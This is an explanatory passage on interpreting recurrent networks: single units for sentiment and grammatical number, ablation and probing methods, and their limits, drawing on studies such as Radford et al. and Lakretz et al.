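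They also chose these units by inspection and present them as "several examples", but don't say how many units they could not interpret. Chance is unlikely to explain a unit that switches at quotation marks and holds steady for 230 characters in between. A wrong label is a more serious risk. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) mentions a "horse racing" neuron that researchers found responded to racing in general when they generated new contexts for it. The equivalent test for the quote unit would be text in which speech and quotation marks don't occur together, such as dialogue without quotation marks.

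### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit that tracks sentiment, a less mechanical property than punctuation. They trained a network for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (in plain English text, a byte is one character), without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. In this variant, the current input also rescales what the gates receive from the previous hidden state.

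To find out what the network had learned, they ran it on reviews with known sentiment, saved the final cell state after applying tanh, and trained a linear classifier on these 4,096 numbers. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2%.

Radford and colleagues inspected how much each unit contributed to classifying sentiment and found one that contributed far more than the others. After the network processed full-length IMDB film reviews, this unit's values formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive reviews. A simple threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. The researchers took the small gap to mean that this unit's value held almost everything the network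 retained about sentiment.

Tracking sentiment helps a network trained only to predict text, because a review that has been enthusiastic so far will probably continue that way. It is less obvious why this information should gather in one unit. Radford and colleagues speculate that the gates may encourage it. Gates multiply a vector unit by unit, so preserving a fact stored in one unit requires only one forget gate to stay open, rather than the 100 required for a fact spread over 100 units.

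Radford and colleagues also controlled the sentiment unit while the network wrote reviews. The network writes by picking a character according to its own predictions, reading that character as its next input, and repeating. At every step, they fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 and left the other units free. With +1, the network wrote about the best hammock ever and a product that does what it should. With −1, it wrote about wasted money and broken goods, but the results were less consistent. Every negative sample contained some negative sentences, and some also contained positive ones. One begins by praising a "great little item" before describing the difficulty of attaching it to a crib. Radford and colleagues suspect the cause is an imbalance in the training data, which has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

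This is better evidence than coloured text because it shows that the unit can influence what the network writes. But the paper prints only a handful of samples for each setting, gives no success rate, and includes no comparison with another unit held at +1 or −1. These values are also extreme. If $h$ was the quantity held fixed, as the paper's wording suggests, the unit never quite reaches them in normal running, let alone stays there for a whole review. The test is therefore better evidence of what the unit can do when held at an extreme value than of how much the network ordinarily depends on it.

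### How an L1 penalty favours single units

Radford and colleagues fitted their classifier with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}(w) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The L1 penalty was chosen because it worked better than the usual L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, when there were few labelled examples. Most of the thousands of units are irrelevant to sentiment, so a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero makes the classifier less likely to rely on chance correlations. The penalty also affects which units a researcher notices.

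Suppose unit A has the value $s$ whenever the sentiment is $s$, unit B has the value $0.9s$, and the classifier needs a score of $s$. The L1 penalty is 1 if all the weight is on A, $1/0.9 = 1.11$ if it is all on B, and somewhere in between for any mixture, so the classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. The L2 penalty is lowest when A has a weight of 0.55 and B has a weight of 0.50, which gives a penalty of 0.55, compared with 1 for A alone. The units are the same in both cases, and B is nearly as informative as A, but someone who read only the L1 weights would conclude that B has nothing to do with sentiment.

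The constant $\lambda$ sets how many units remain. *BARTSmiles* (2022) shows this with a network trained on molecules instead of text. With a strong penalty, a single unit predicted one label in a toxicity dataset with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seven units scored 0.987. Researchers could therefore report that the same network encodes toxicity in one unit or in seven, depending on $\lambda$.

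The 92.30% comes from a threshold on one unit, so it doesn't depend on the penalty or any other method used to find that unit. However, the penalty hides the next-best units. To find them, one has to remove the best unit and fit the classifier again.

### What remains without the unit

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) took the released weights of the review network and trained classifiers on all its units, on all units except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two other collections of short reviews, and IMDB.

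| Units available to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, and on the Stanford sentences it rose slightly. With only that unit, accuracy fell by about three points on each of the short-review datasets, but by less than one on IMDB. Radford and colleagues based their claim about "almost all" the information on IMDB, which supports it best of the four datasets.

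Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times with the Stanford sentences. Most of these random groups beat the sentiment unit. This can happen because combining units strengthens the signal more than the noise. If 100 units each carry a weak trace of sentiment plus independent noise of the same size, adding them multiplies the signal by 100 and the noise by only 10. Real units share much of their noise, so the gain is smaller, but a large group of weak units can still predict sentiment better than a single strong unit.

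The comparison is a little unfair to the sentiment unit because it compares one unit with 100. Most other units did badly when tested alone, although a few came close to the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own version of the network and again found a strongly predictive unit, so the discovery was not an accident of one training run. Their unit took negative values for positive text, but the sign doesn't matter because reversing the sign of a unit's candidate and of all its outgoing weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

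They deleted the sentiment unit only from the classifier's input. Inside the LSTM, it still fed into the gates and candidates of every other unit at each step, so the sentiment information in those units may have come partly from it. Their results show that copies of this information exist by the end of a review, but not whether they would exist if the sentiment unit had been silent throughout.

A further test raises the question of what the unit's label should be. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford set. The accuracy of the classifier with all units dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten brought accuracy down to 50.30%. A classifier that used the average cell state over the whole text was robust to this, at 89.13% on the altered Stanford sentences. The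 final cell state evidently gives great weight to whatever came last. Radford and colleagues themselves describe their unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, and "the recent text is favourable" probably describes it better than "this is a positive review". (LSTMs trained on sentiment labels can accumulate evidence over a whole review, along a line of attractors.)

### Sufficient for whom, necessary for what?

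Radford and colleagues found that one unit was nearly enough to read sentiment from the network, while Donnelly and Roegiest found that the unit was dispensable. These findings can both be true if a network stores the same information more than once.

A network can depend on a unit that a probe doesn't need. Suppose we replace the single bracket unit, which has an output weight of 3 to the score for ")", with two identical units that each have a weight of 1.5. A probe can read an open bracket perfectly from either unit, so each is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because if we delete one from the probe's input, the probe can use the other. The network, however, adds the contributions of both. Just after an opening bracket, the two units together multiply the odds of ")" by about ten. If we ablate one of them, the remaining unit multiplies the odds by only about three.

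For the sentiment unit, that leaves four separate questions:

| Question | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the unit enough to read sentiment? | Threshold on the unit | Nearly, on IMDB; about three points worse on short reviews |
| Does a classifier need it? | Delete it from the classifier's input | Hardly |
| Can it steer the output? | Fix it at +1 or −1 during generation | Yes in the printed samples, with lapses and no success rate |
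| Does the network need it to predict text? | Ablate it while the network runs | Neither paper reports this |

### Are selective units the important ones?

The question about need has had more attention in image recognition. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image and then ablated it to see how much the network suffered. Their selectivity index is

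$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for pictures of a seven and 0.1 for other digits scores 0.8.

A selective unit is not necessarily important to the network. In networks that recognise handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by ablating it was only 0.095. In networks that classify small colour photographs it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage, mostly because of the early layers. Networks that had memorised random labels also relied more on individual units than networks that had learned real patterns, so a single unit that is unusually informative might be a sign of memorisation. The review network probably did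 not memorise its training text, though, because it went through the 38 billion bytes only once.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit could seriously harm the recognition of particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives two reasons why overall accuracy is a poor guide to a unit's importance. Improvements in some classes may cancel out losses in another, and when units back each other up, removing only one at a time makes each look unimportant. It adds that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether the network had to learn such units.

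Units that are easier to describe do not always go with higher accuracy. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) scored units by how well a logical formula described when they were active. An image classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated its more describable units, but a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate on such inputs. The paper suggests that simple rules describe the second network's units well because those units have learned to respond to superficial cues in the data.

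None of these studies examined units in an LSTM's state, and Morcos and colleagues caution that they measured preferences for whole classes, not for features such as "inside a quotation". The results still justify ablating a unit before calling it important, and measuring how the ablation affects the specific behaviour the unit supposedly supports.

### Tools for finding units

Looking through thousands of units by eye is slow and invites cherry-picking, so researchers have built tools for it. In *LSTMVis* (2016), Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues let the user start from a phrase. The user selects a stretch of text from step $a$ to step $b$ and sets a threshold $\ell$, and the tool collects every unit that stays "on" throughout:

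$$S = \{\,j : h_{t,j} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

The user can also require that these units be off just before or after the phrase. The tool then searches the whole dataset for other stretches where largely the same units are on, and displays the 50 best matches. (The letter $h$ here can stand for either vector; Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with.)

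In an LSTM with 650 units per layer, trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase in the tool returned almost only other noun phrases. A check outside the tool compared the on-off patterns for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus, and the two kinds largely separated. The network distinguished these phrases by groups of units. Single units with a clear meaning were rare in text, with "a few exceptions (quotes, brackets, and commas)". Karpathy and colleagues' examples involve much the same features, which suggests that those examples were real but unrepresentative.

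In an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, by contrast, single units switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues attribute this to the regular, repeating structure of the data. They stress that the tool can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them.

A second approach starts from the words and measures how the units respond to them. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Ming, Cao and colleagues measured the change in each unit when the network reads a given word, $\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and averaged it over the contexts in which the word occurs. They put these averages in a table of units by words, and their program groups the units that respond to similar words. They found that almost every word changed almost every unit, and that a single unit could respond strongly to a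 set of words.

Averages of this kind show which inputs change a unit's activation, but they may not show what the unit stores. A unit that tracks strings in computer code rises at the opening quotation mark and falls at the closing one. Both marks are the same character, so the unit's average response to it could be close to zero. The tool also displays the full distribution of responses to a selected word, which would have two separate peaks for such a unit.

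### How researchers judge such claims today

*Polysemantic* units, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, have since become a central topic in research on how networks work inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a demanding standard for saying that a neuron represents the concept "blue". The neuron must be strongly active whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing its value must shift the network's output towards or away from blue things. Because many neurons don't meet this standard, researchers have increasingly turned to patterns across units. For example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment in the language model GPT-2 small as a direction to which many neurons contribute. One of these neurons responds to negative words after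 a contraction of "not", and another responds to "however" after something negative.

For any claim that a component causes a behaviour, Barez and colleagues recommend measuring

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

where $M$ is the network's performance on the behaviour. $M_{\text{without}}$ is its performance with the component ablated, and $M_{\text{only}}$ its performance with everything else replaced by reference values. They want both compared with random components of the same size. They also recommend swapping activations between inputs, checking the effect on unrelated behaviours, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds.

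Sufficiency in this sense is far stricter than sufficiency for a classifier. If every unit except the sentiment unit were frozen, the review network could not spell, so no single unit would be sufficient for writing a positive review. It is fairer to require that a unit be necessary and specific. Holding its value fixed should change the sentiment of the text but leave grammar, topic and length roughly unchanged.

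By these standards, the evidence for the sentiment unit is good on repeated training and on reading, and reasonably good on steering. The experiments above did not test whether the unit is necessary or specific. The obvious next step is to hold its output at a neutral value throughout a review, measure how much worse the network predicts words of praise and complaint, and compare that with the effect of doing the same to other single units. Researchers have run such ablations on LSTM units that track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

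## How do weights and state work together to make a verb agree with its subject?

Present-tense English verbs change depending on whether their subject is singular or plural (its grammatical number), as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". In "the boy near the cars greets", the subject is singular but the noun right before the verb is plural. A network that reads one word at a time has to keep the number of "boy" in its state while it reads "near the cars", without replacing it with the number of "cars".

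*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tests whether LSTMs can make a verb agree with its subject when a noun of a different number stands between them. The network reads the words up to the verb, and the researcher checks whether it predicts the singular or the plural form. The noun in between is called an *attractor*. Attractors also lead people into mistakes, such as "the key to the cabinets are on the table", where "cabinets" is the attractor.

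Sentences without attractors make the test too easy. A network that received only the nouns of each Wikipedia sentence still chose the right number for the verb about 95% of the time, because many sentences are short and the subject is often next to the verb. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor.

Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM with 50 units directly on this task, using about 121,500 sentence beginnings labelled "singular" or "plural". It erred on 0.83% of sentences overall and 17.6% of those with four attractors. One unit carried the number of "toy" through "the toy of the boys", but switched to the number of "boys" after "the toy that the boys", where the next verb agrees with "boys". An LSTM of the same size trained only to predict the next word made eight times as many errors, and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google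 language model with 8,192 units in each of two layers still chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone does not teach an LSTM agreement.

### A language model that passes the test

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, came to a different conclusion. They trained LSTMs with two layers of 650 units to predict the next word in Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, using 90 million words per language and a vocabulary of 50,000. On the sentences of Linzen and colleagues, the English network did far better than the Google model and came close to the directly trained LSTM. The researchers credit careful tuning but leave open which differences mattered most.

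They also worried that a network could get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right just by learning that dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. So they replaced every content word in their test sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the nonsense sentences, while native speakers' accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88.4%. In English, the network's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.1%, but the English test contained only 41 original sentences, all of two difficult kinds. An English LSTM that could use only five words at a time scored 70.2% on the original sentences and 58.2% on the nonsense ones.

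The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) takes these results to mean that word prediction can teach a network a substantial amount about long-distance agreement, including something like the notion of a subject. Researchers cannot tell from accuracy figures how the network does this, but Gulordava and colleagues released their models, which let others examine the models' internals.

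### Ablating 1,300 units one at a time

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, built test sentences for the English model from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then ran the tests once for each of the model's 1,300 units, with that unit's activation fixed at zero.

Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a dash where ablation reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

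| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. No other ablation consistently reduced the network's accuracy to chance, about 50%, on the sentences with attractors. Ablating either unit made little difference when the verb directly followed its subject.

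Accuracy falls only to about 50%. It would fall towards zero if the rest of the network simply used the latest noun. In the last row, both nouns are plural, so the latest noun gives the right answer, yet removing the plural unit still lowers accuracy by more than 20 points.

Ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy on the natural sentences of Linzen and colleagues from 93.9% to 75.3%, while ablating unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. Those sentences mix easy and hard cases, so a researcher who had used only them might have missed unit 988.

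### From "boy" to "greets", gate by gate

Lakretz and colleagues worked out what a singular unit's gates would have to do to carry the subject's number to the verb, then compared this with the recorded values. The table shows the scheme applied to "the boy near the cars".

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate | Cell state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | near 0, which clears old content | near 1 | no prediction | "singular" |
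| near | near 1 | near 0 | no prediction | "singular" |
| the | near 1 | near 0 | no prediction | "singular" |
| cars | near 1 | near 0 | near 1, because the verb comes next | "singular" |

With a plural subject, the input gate of the singular unit stays shut and the plural unit stores the number instead. The real units follow this scheme, except that the input gate has only partly closed on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compounds, in which the second noun determines the number. The delay may also explain how the cell state of unit 988 gets below −1 just before the verb, since a single step can change it by at most 1.

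The singular unit represents "singular" with a negative value. Its weights to the output layer are negative for singular verb forms and positive for plural ones, so a negative value raises the scores of singular forms and lowers those of plural forms. Suppose the unit's $h$ is −0.8 and its weights are −2 to "greets" and 2 to "greet" (invented round numbers). The unit then adds 1.6 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.6 from the score of "greet", which multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 25. Two units that Lakretz and colleagues picked arbitrarily for comparison did not have weights divided this way between singular and plural forms.

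The word "cars" has to open the input gate of the plural unit in "the cars" but leave it shut in "the boy near the cars". The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the state.

### Unit 1150 and its weights to the gates

To find units that could control the gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for information about sentence structure. They labelled each word with the number of phrases still open at that point. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", for example, the count climbs to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". They fitted a linear model to predict this count from the hidden state, using data in which the count did not simply increase with position in the sentence. The model explained 85% of the variation in the count.

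A small set of units had unusually large weights in the linear model. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated the whole set, accuracy dropped significantly more than with random sets of the same size in three of the four template conditions with attractors, and the difference narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Only one of these units, number 1150, was easy to interpret. Its cell state rises from the subject onwards, stays positive up to the verb, and drops abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb separates the two.

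Unit 1150's connections to the number units also fit this behaviour. Lakretz and colleagues compared the weights connecting unit 1150 to the number units' gates with the weights from all other units in the layer, after scaling each weight by the highest activity of the unit it comes from. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average.

| Weight from unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
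|---|---|---|
| plural unit 776 | z = 8.1 | z = −16.2 |
| singular unit 988 | z = 11.2 | z = −7.2 |

For either number unit, the two gates are

$$f_t = \sigma(a_t + u_f\, h_{t-1}), \qquad i_t = \sigma(b_t + u_i\, h_{t-1})$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state of unit 1150 after the previous word, $u_f$ and $u_i$ are its weights to the two gates, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are everything else that feeds into them. Take $u_f = 4$, $u_i = -4$ and, for simplicity, $a_t = b_t = 0$ (again invented numbers). If unit 1150 is at 0.7, the forget gate is at 0.94 and the input gate at 0.06, so the number unit keeps what it has and ignores the new word. If unit 1150 falls to −0.7, the values swap, and the number unit drops its old content and takes in something new. One unit can thus send what Lakretz and colleagues call a "remember flag" and an "update flag" over the same two connections.

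While the network reads "the boy near the cars", its state contains two facts about this sentence. The cell state of unit 988 indicates that the subject is singular, and unit 1150 indicates that the verb is still to come. The rule "keep the subject's number until its verb arrives" is in the weights from unit 1150 to the gates, and these weights are the same whether the subject is "boy" or "boys". The network's weights also contain the facts about single words that the rule needs. Linzen and colleagues found that their network's learned input vectors for nouns separated singular from plural almost perfectly along one direction, and the output weights of units 776 and 988 likewise separate singular from plural verb forms.

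The evidence for the rule is less direct than the evidence for the number units. Ablating unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so other units probably help control the gates. Lakretz and colleagues inferred the effect of the connections from their size and sign. They did not change the connections, or force unit 1150 to a negative value mid-sentence to see whether "cars" would then overwrite "boy".

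A separate study of the same network, *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020), adds some support. The researchers took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and replaced everything before a ", and" with text from elsewhere in the novel. They measured how many words it took for the difference between the original and altered runs to halve in each second-layer unit. It took under three words for about 70% of the units, about seven for unit 1150 and about three for the number units. The time may be this short for the number units, which carry number over long distances, because a new clause begins after ", and", so a new subject probably soon replaces the old one.

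Chien and colleagues chose their measure without reference to grammar. Even so, they found that unit 1150 had more strong connections to the input and forget gates of other units than any other unit in the layer.

### The number of the latest noun

The two number units cannot be the whole mechanism, since the network still handles "the boy greets" without either of them. Lakretz and colleagues left both units out and trained a linear classifier to tell from the rest of the network's activity at the subject whether the subject was singular or plural. They then applied it to the activity at each later word, using only sentences with an attractor. A score of 1 meant the classifier was always right, 0.5 meant chance, and 0 meant it was always wrong. The score stayed fairly high up to the word before the attractor, then fell to zero around the attractor, where the classifier detected the number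 of "cars" instead of the subject's.

The state therefore holds two codes for grammatical number at once. One is in units 776 and 988 and keeps the subject's number, while the other is spread over many units and follows the latest noun. Ten second-layer units clearly belong to the second code. Like those of units 776 and 988, their output weights separate singular from plural verbs, but their values switch when a new noun arrives. Ablating all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten.

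The two codes agree in most sentences, and when they conflict the wrong one can win. Lakretz and colleagues observed that units 776 and 988 nearly always favoured the correct form, even in sentences where the network as a whole chose the wrong one. They suspect interference from the ten short-range units but did not test this. If they are right, some agreement errors occur even though the correct number is in the state, which makes them errors of use and not of memory. (The next section turns to what probes of the whole hidden state reveal about such errors in the same model.)

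### Twenty more networks

Lakretz and colleagues report in a footnote that they replicated their key findings with other random seeds and training settings, but they give no figures. If so, units 776 and 988 were probably not an accident of one training run.

In a follow-up study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined the Italian model of Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more like it from different random starting weights. In 19 of the 20 networks, the unit whose ablation did the most damage had a gate pattern similar to that of the English number units. Seven of these units used positive values for one grammatical number and negative values for the other, whereas the English network had a separate unit for each.

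Single units mattered less than in English, however. Removing one unit did not bring accuracy down to chance in any of the 20 networks. In the original Italian model, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Lakretz and colleagues then removed units in order of their individual effects. On these sentences, every network reached chance within three removals, and the average did so after two. The networks also store grammatical gender in a few units, through a separate but similar mechanism.

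Training these LSTMs thus regularly produces a few units that store number. It is uncertain whether it also regularly produces a syntax unit like unit 1150. The follow-up did not look for syntax units in Italian, for lack of suitable data, and only argues that something similar must control the gates. Chien and colleagues also examined a GRU and an LSTM with 100 units per layer. In both, as in the larger network, few units retained context for a long time, but unlike those in the larger network, these units did not have strong connections to other units' gates.

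### Two subjects at once

If one or two units store the subject's number, the network should have trouble with sentences in which a second subject appears before the first one's verb. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the girl loves the son and the son avoids someone. After "girl", the network needs the number of "girl" for "loves" and the number of "son" for "avoids". Counting is enough for nested brackets but not for this, because one subject can be singular and the other plural, and the network has to keep track of which is which.

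To test this, the follow-up used four kinds of Italian sentence. In *successive* sentences, such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. In *nested* sentences, the second subject and its verb come between the first subject and its verb. Both types had a short version, with the second subject right before its verb, and a long version, with a phrase such as "next to the fathers" between them.

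The network made almost no errors on successive sentences. Unit 815 stored the number of "son", returned to about zero after "says", and then stored the number of "friend". In nested sentences, the unit carried the number of the first subject past the inner subject and verb to the last verb. The network got the inner verb right more often than not when it directly followed its subject, presumably with the help of short-range units. When a phrase separated them and the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance, mostly giving the inner verb the number of the outer subject, which unit 815 was still storing.

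Lakretz and colleagues predicted that people would show the same weakness if they relied on a similarly small store. They asked 61 Italian-speaking students to read 540 sentences, word by word on a screen, and to press a key when something was wrong. A third of the sentences had a verb that didn't agree in number with its subject. When the two subjects differed in number, the students, like the network, did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one. They missed more of the errors there, although the outer verb is always further from its subject.

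Unlike the network, the students did slightly better than chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences (p = 0.028), and adding a phrase before that verb did not significantly increase the effect of a mismatch between the subjects. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the students judged verbs they had seen, while the network predicted verbs it had not. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may be able to hold two such subjects where the LSTM can hold one. They conclude that the network lacks genuine recursion, the ability to apply a procedure within itself.

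### Has the network learned syntax?

The 2019 paper claims that the network has, "to some extent", learned to build and use representations of sentence structure. A sceptic can reply that simpler rules give the same answers. One such rule, *agree with the first noun*, was proposed by other researchers in 2018 and gets every sentence in the ablation table right. Another, *agree with the latest noun*, clearly does not describe the whole network, because it would always choose a plural verb after "the boy near the cars", where the network correctly chooses the singular about 87% of the time.

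In successive sentences, unit 815 drops the first noun and stores a later one, which counts against the first-noun rule. In nested sentences, it keeps the outer subject past the next verb, which belongs to the inner subject, so it isn't simply storing each noun until the next verb either. In English, unit 1150 likewise stays active through a relative clause and its verb. The sceptic therefore needs a surface rule that treats "the son says that" differently from "the son that the girl", and with enough such conditions, a surface rule becomes hard to tell apart from a partial grammar.

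Other results cast doubt on how far LSTMs rely on syntax for agreement. Gulordava and colleagues' tests with nonsense sentences show that agreement does not depend entirely on meaning or familiar word combinations, but accuracy on English sentences with an embedded clause fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when the content words were random. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) developed a method that divides a prediction into parts due to syntactic cues, meaning and the model's own biases. They found that LSTMs rely strongly on default reasoning, in which the network gives one answer unless the sentence contains evidence against it.

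The Italian networks have such a default. After Lakretz and colleagues ablated enough number units, the networks gave plural subjects followed by a singular noun a singular verb about 90% of the time. The singular noun alone doesn't explain these errors, because accuracy fell less for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. But a default is compatible with a grammatical rule, because a network that defaults to singular until it meets a plural subject still has to identify the subject and retain it until the verb.

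On balance, the evidence supports a modest claim that the network tracks syntax. It distinguishes a subject from other nouns and keeps its number across intervening phrases and clauses, which a rule based only on the first or latest noun could not do. However, it does this for only one distant subject at a time, with help from defaults and from a code that ignores sentence structure. Its failure on nested sentences is hard to explain if it has learned a general grammar, since a grammar that allows one clause inside another would treat the inner and outer subjects the same way.

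Not every network that learns from text has that limit. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a recent large language model outperformed humans on almost all the nested agreement structures tested. Most current language models are transformers, which can use their activations for every earlier word and so do not have to fit the whole sentence into one state. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed the features for "plural" from the activations at the subject noun in Pythia-70M, a small transformer, and the model then produced singular verbs. In the LSTM, by contrast, the only information about "boy" available at the verb is what the gates have let through.

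## What can be read from the whole hidden state, and does the network use it?

Units 776 and 988 stood out in the agreement network because ablating either one noticeably hurt the network's performance. If the network had spread the subject's number over 200 units, ablating them one at a time might have revealed nothing. A probe can find such a distributed code because it reads every unit in a layer and learns how much weight to give each one. But the probe is itself trained, so its accuracy depends on what it learned as well as on what the hidden state contains.

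### Building a probe

To probe for the subject's number, a researcher saves $h$ or $c$ after each word of many sentences, labels each vector "singular" or "plural", and trains a classifier on part of the data. For a layer of 650 units, a linear probe has 650 weights and a bias. Its accuracy on the remaining sentences is meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

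Careful studies also use different words in the training and test sentences. If "boy" occurs in both, the probe can memorise that word's label without finding any general code for grammatical number. A probe with hidden layers can find codes that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's hidden state.

A probe also finds only properties that someone has thought to label. *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models* (Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) clustered the hidden states of an LSTM trained on *War and Peace* without using labels. One experiment kept only the states after spaces and line breaks, where the network has to predict the first letter of a word. One cluster captured 89.9% of modal verbs, such as "will" and "could". Another contained past-tense verbs like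 "replied" and "exclaimed", always after the end of a quotation. Most clusters were less interesting, with only one or two different words or a shared punctuation mark.

### Two strategies for the same sum

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to find out how a network solved arithmetic with nested brackets, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The network read one number, sign or bracket at a time and had to output the answer, here −1. It was a GRU with 15 units, so $h$ was its whole state.

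There are at least two ways to do such a sum from left to right. The *recursive* strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the outer result until the inner one is finished. The *cumulative* strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It doesn't need to store intermediate results, but it must store the signs in front of open brackets. In the example, two minus signs apply to the 3, so the cumulative strategy adds it.

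| After reading | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

After the 3, the state should contain −1 if the network follows the recursive strategy and 6 if it follows the cumulative strategy. Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe for each strategy to predict its sequence of values from $h$. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between the predicted and required values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A third probe predicted with 93% accuracy whether the network should add or subtract the next number in expressions of this length, although the training expressions had at most seven numbers.

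The comparison is more convincing than a single high score would be. Both probes for the running values were linear and read the same states, so the gap between them cannot come from one probe being more powerful. The score of 0.52 is weak evidence that the network partly uses the recursive strategy, because the two strategies often require the same value, as in the first and last rows of the table.

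The match with the cumulative strategy is imperfect. The cumulative probe did very well on expressions whose brackets open at the start, but poorly on those whose brackets all close at the end, as in (5 − (2 + (3 − 4))). The latter should be easy, because the strategy never has to return to an earlier sign. The network's own answers were also much worse on these expressions, so the probe's errors may simply reflect errors in the network's computation. The probe's values also changed gradually, whereas the strategy's total stays constant and then jumps. Hupkes and colleagues therefore claim only that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. They did not change the running total to see whether the answer would change with it.

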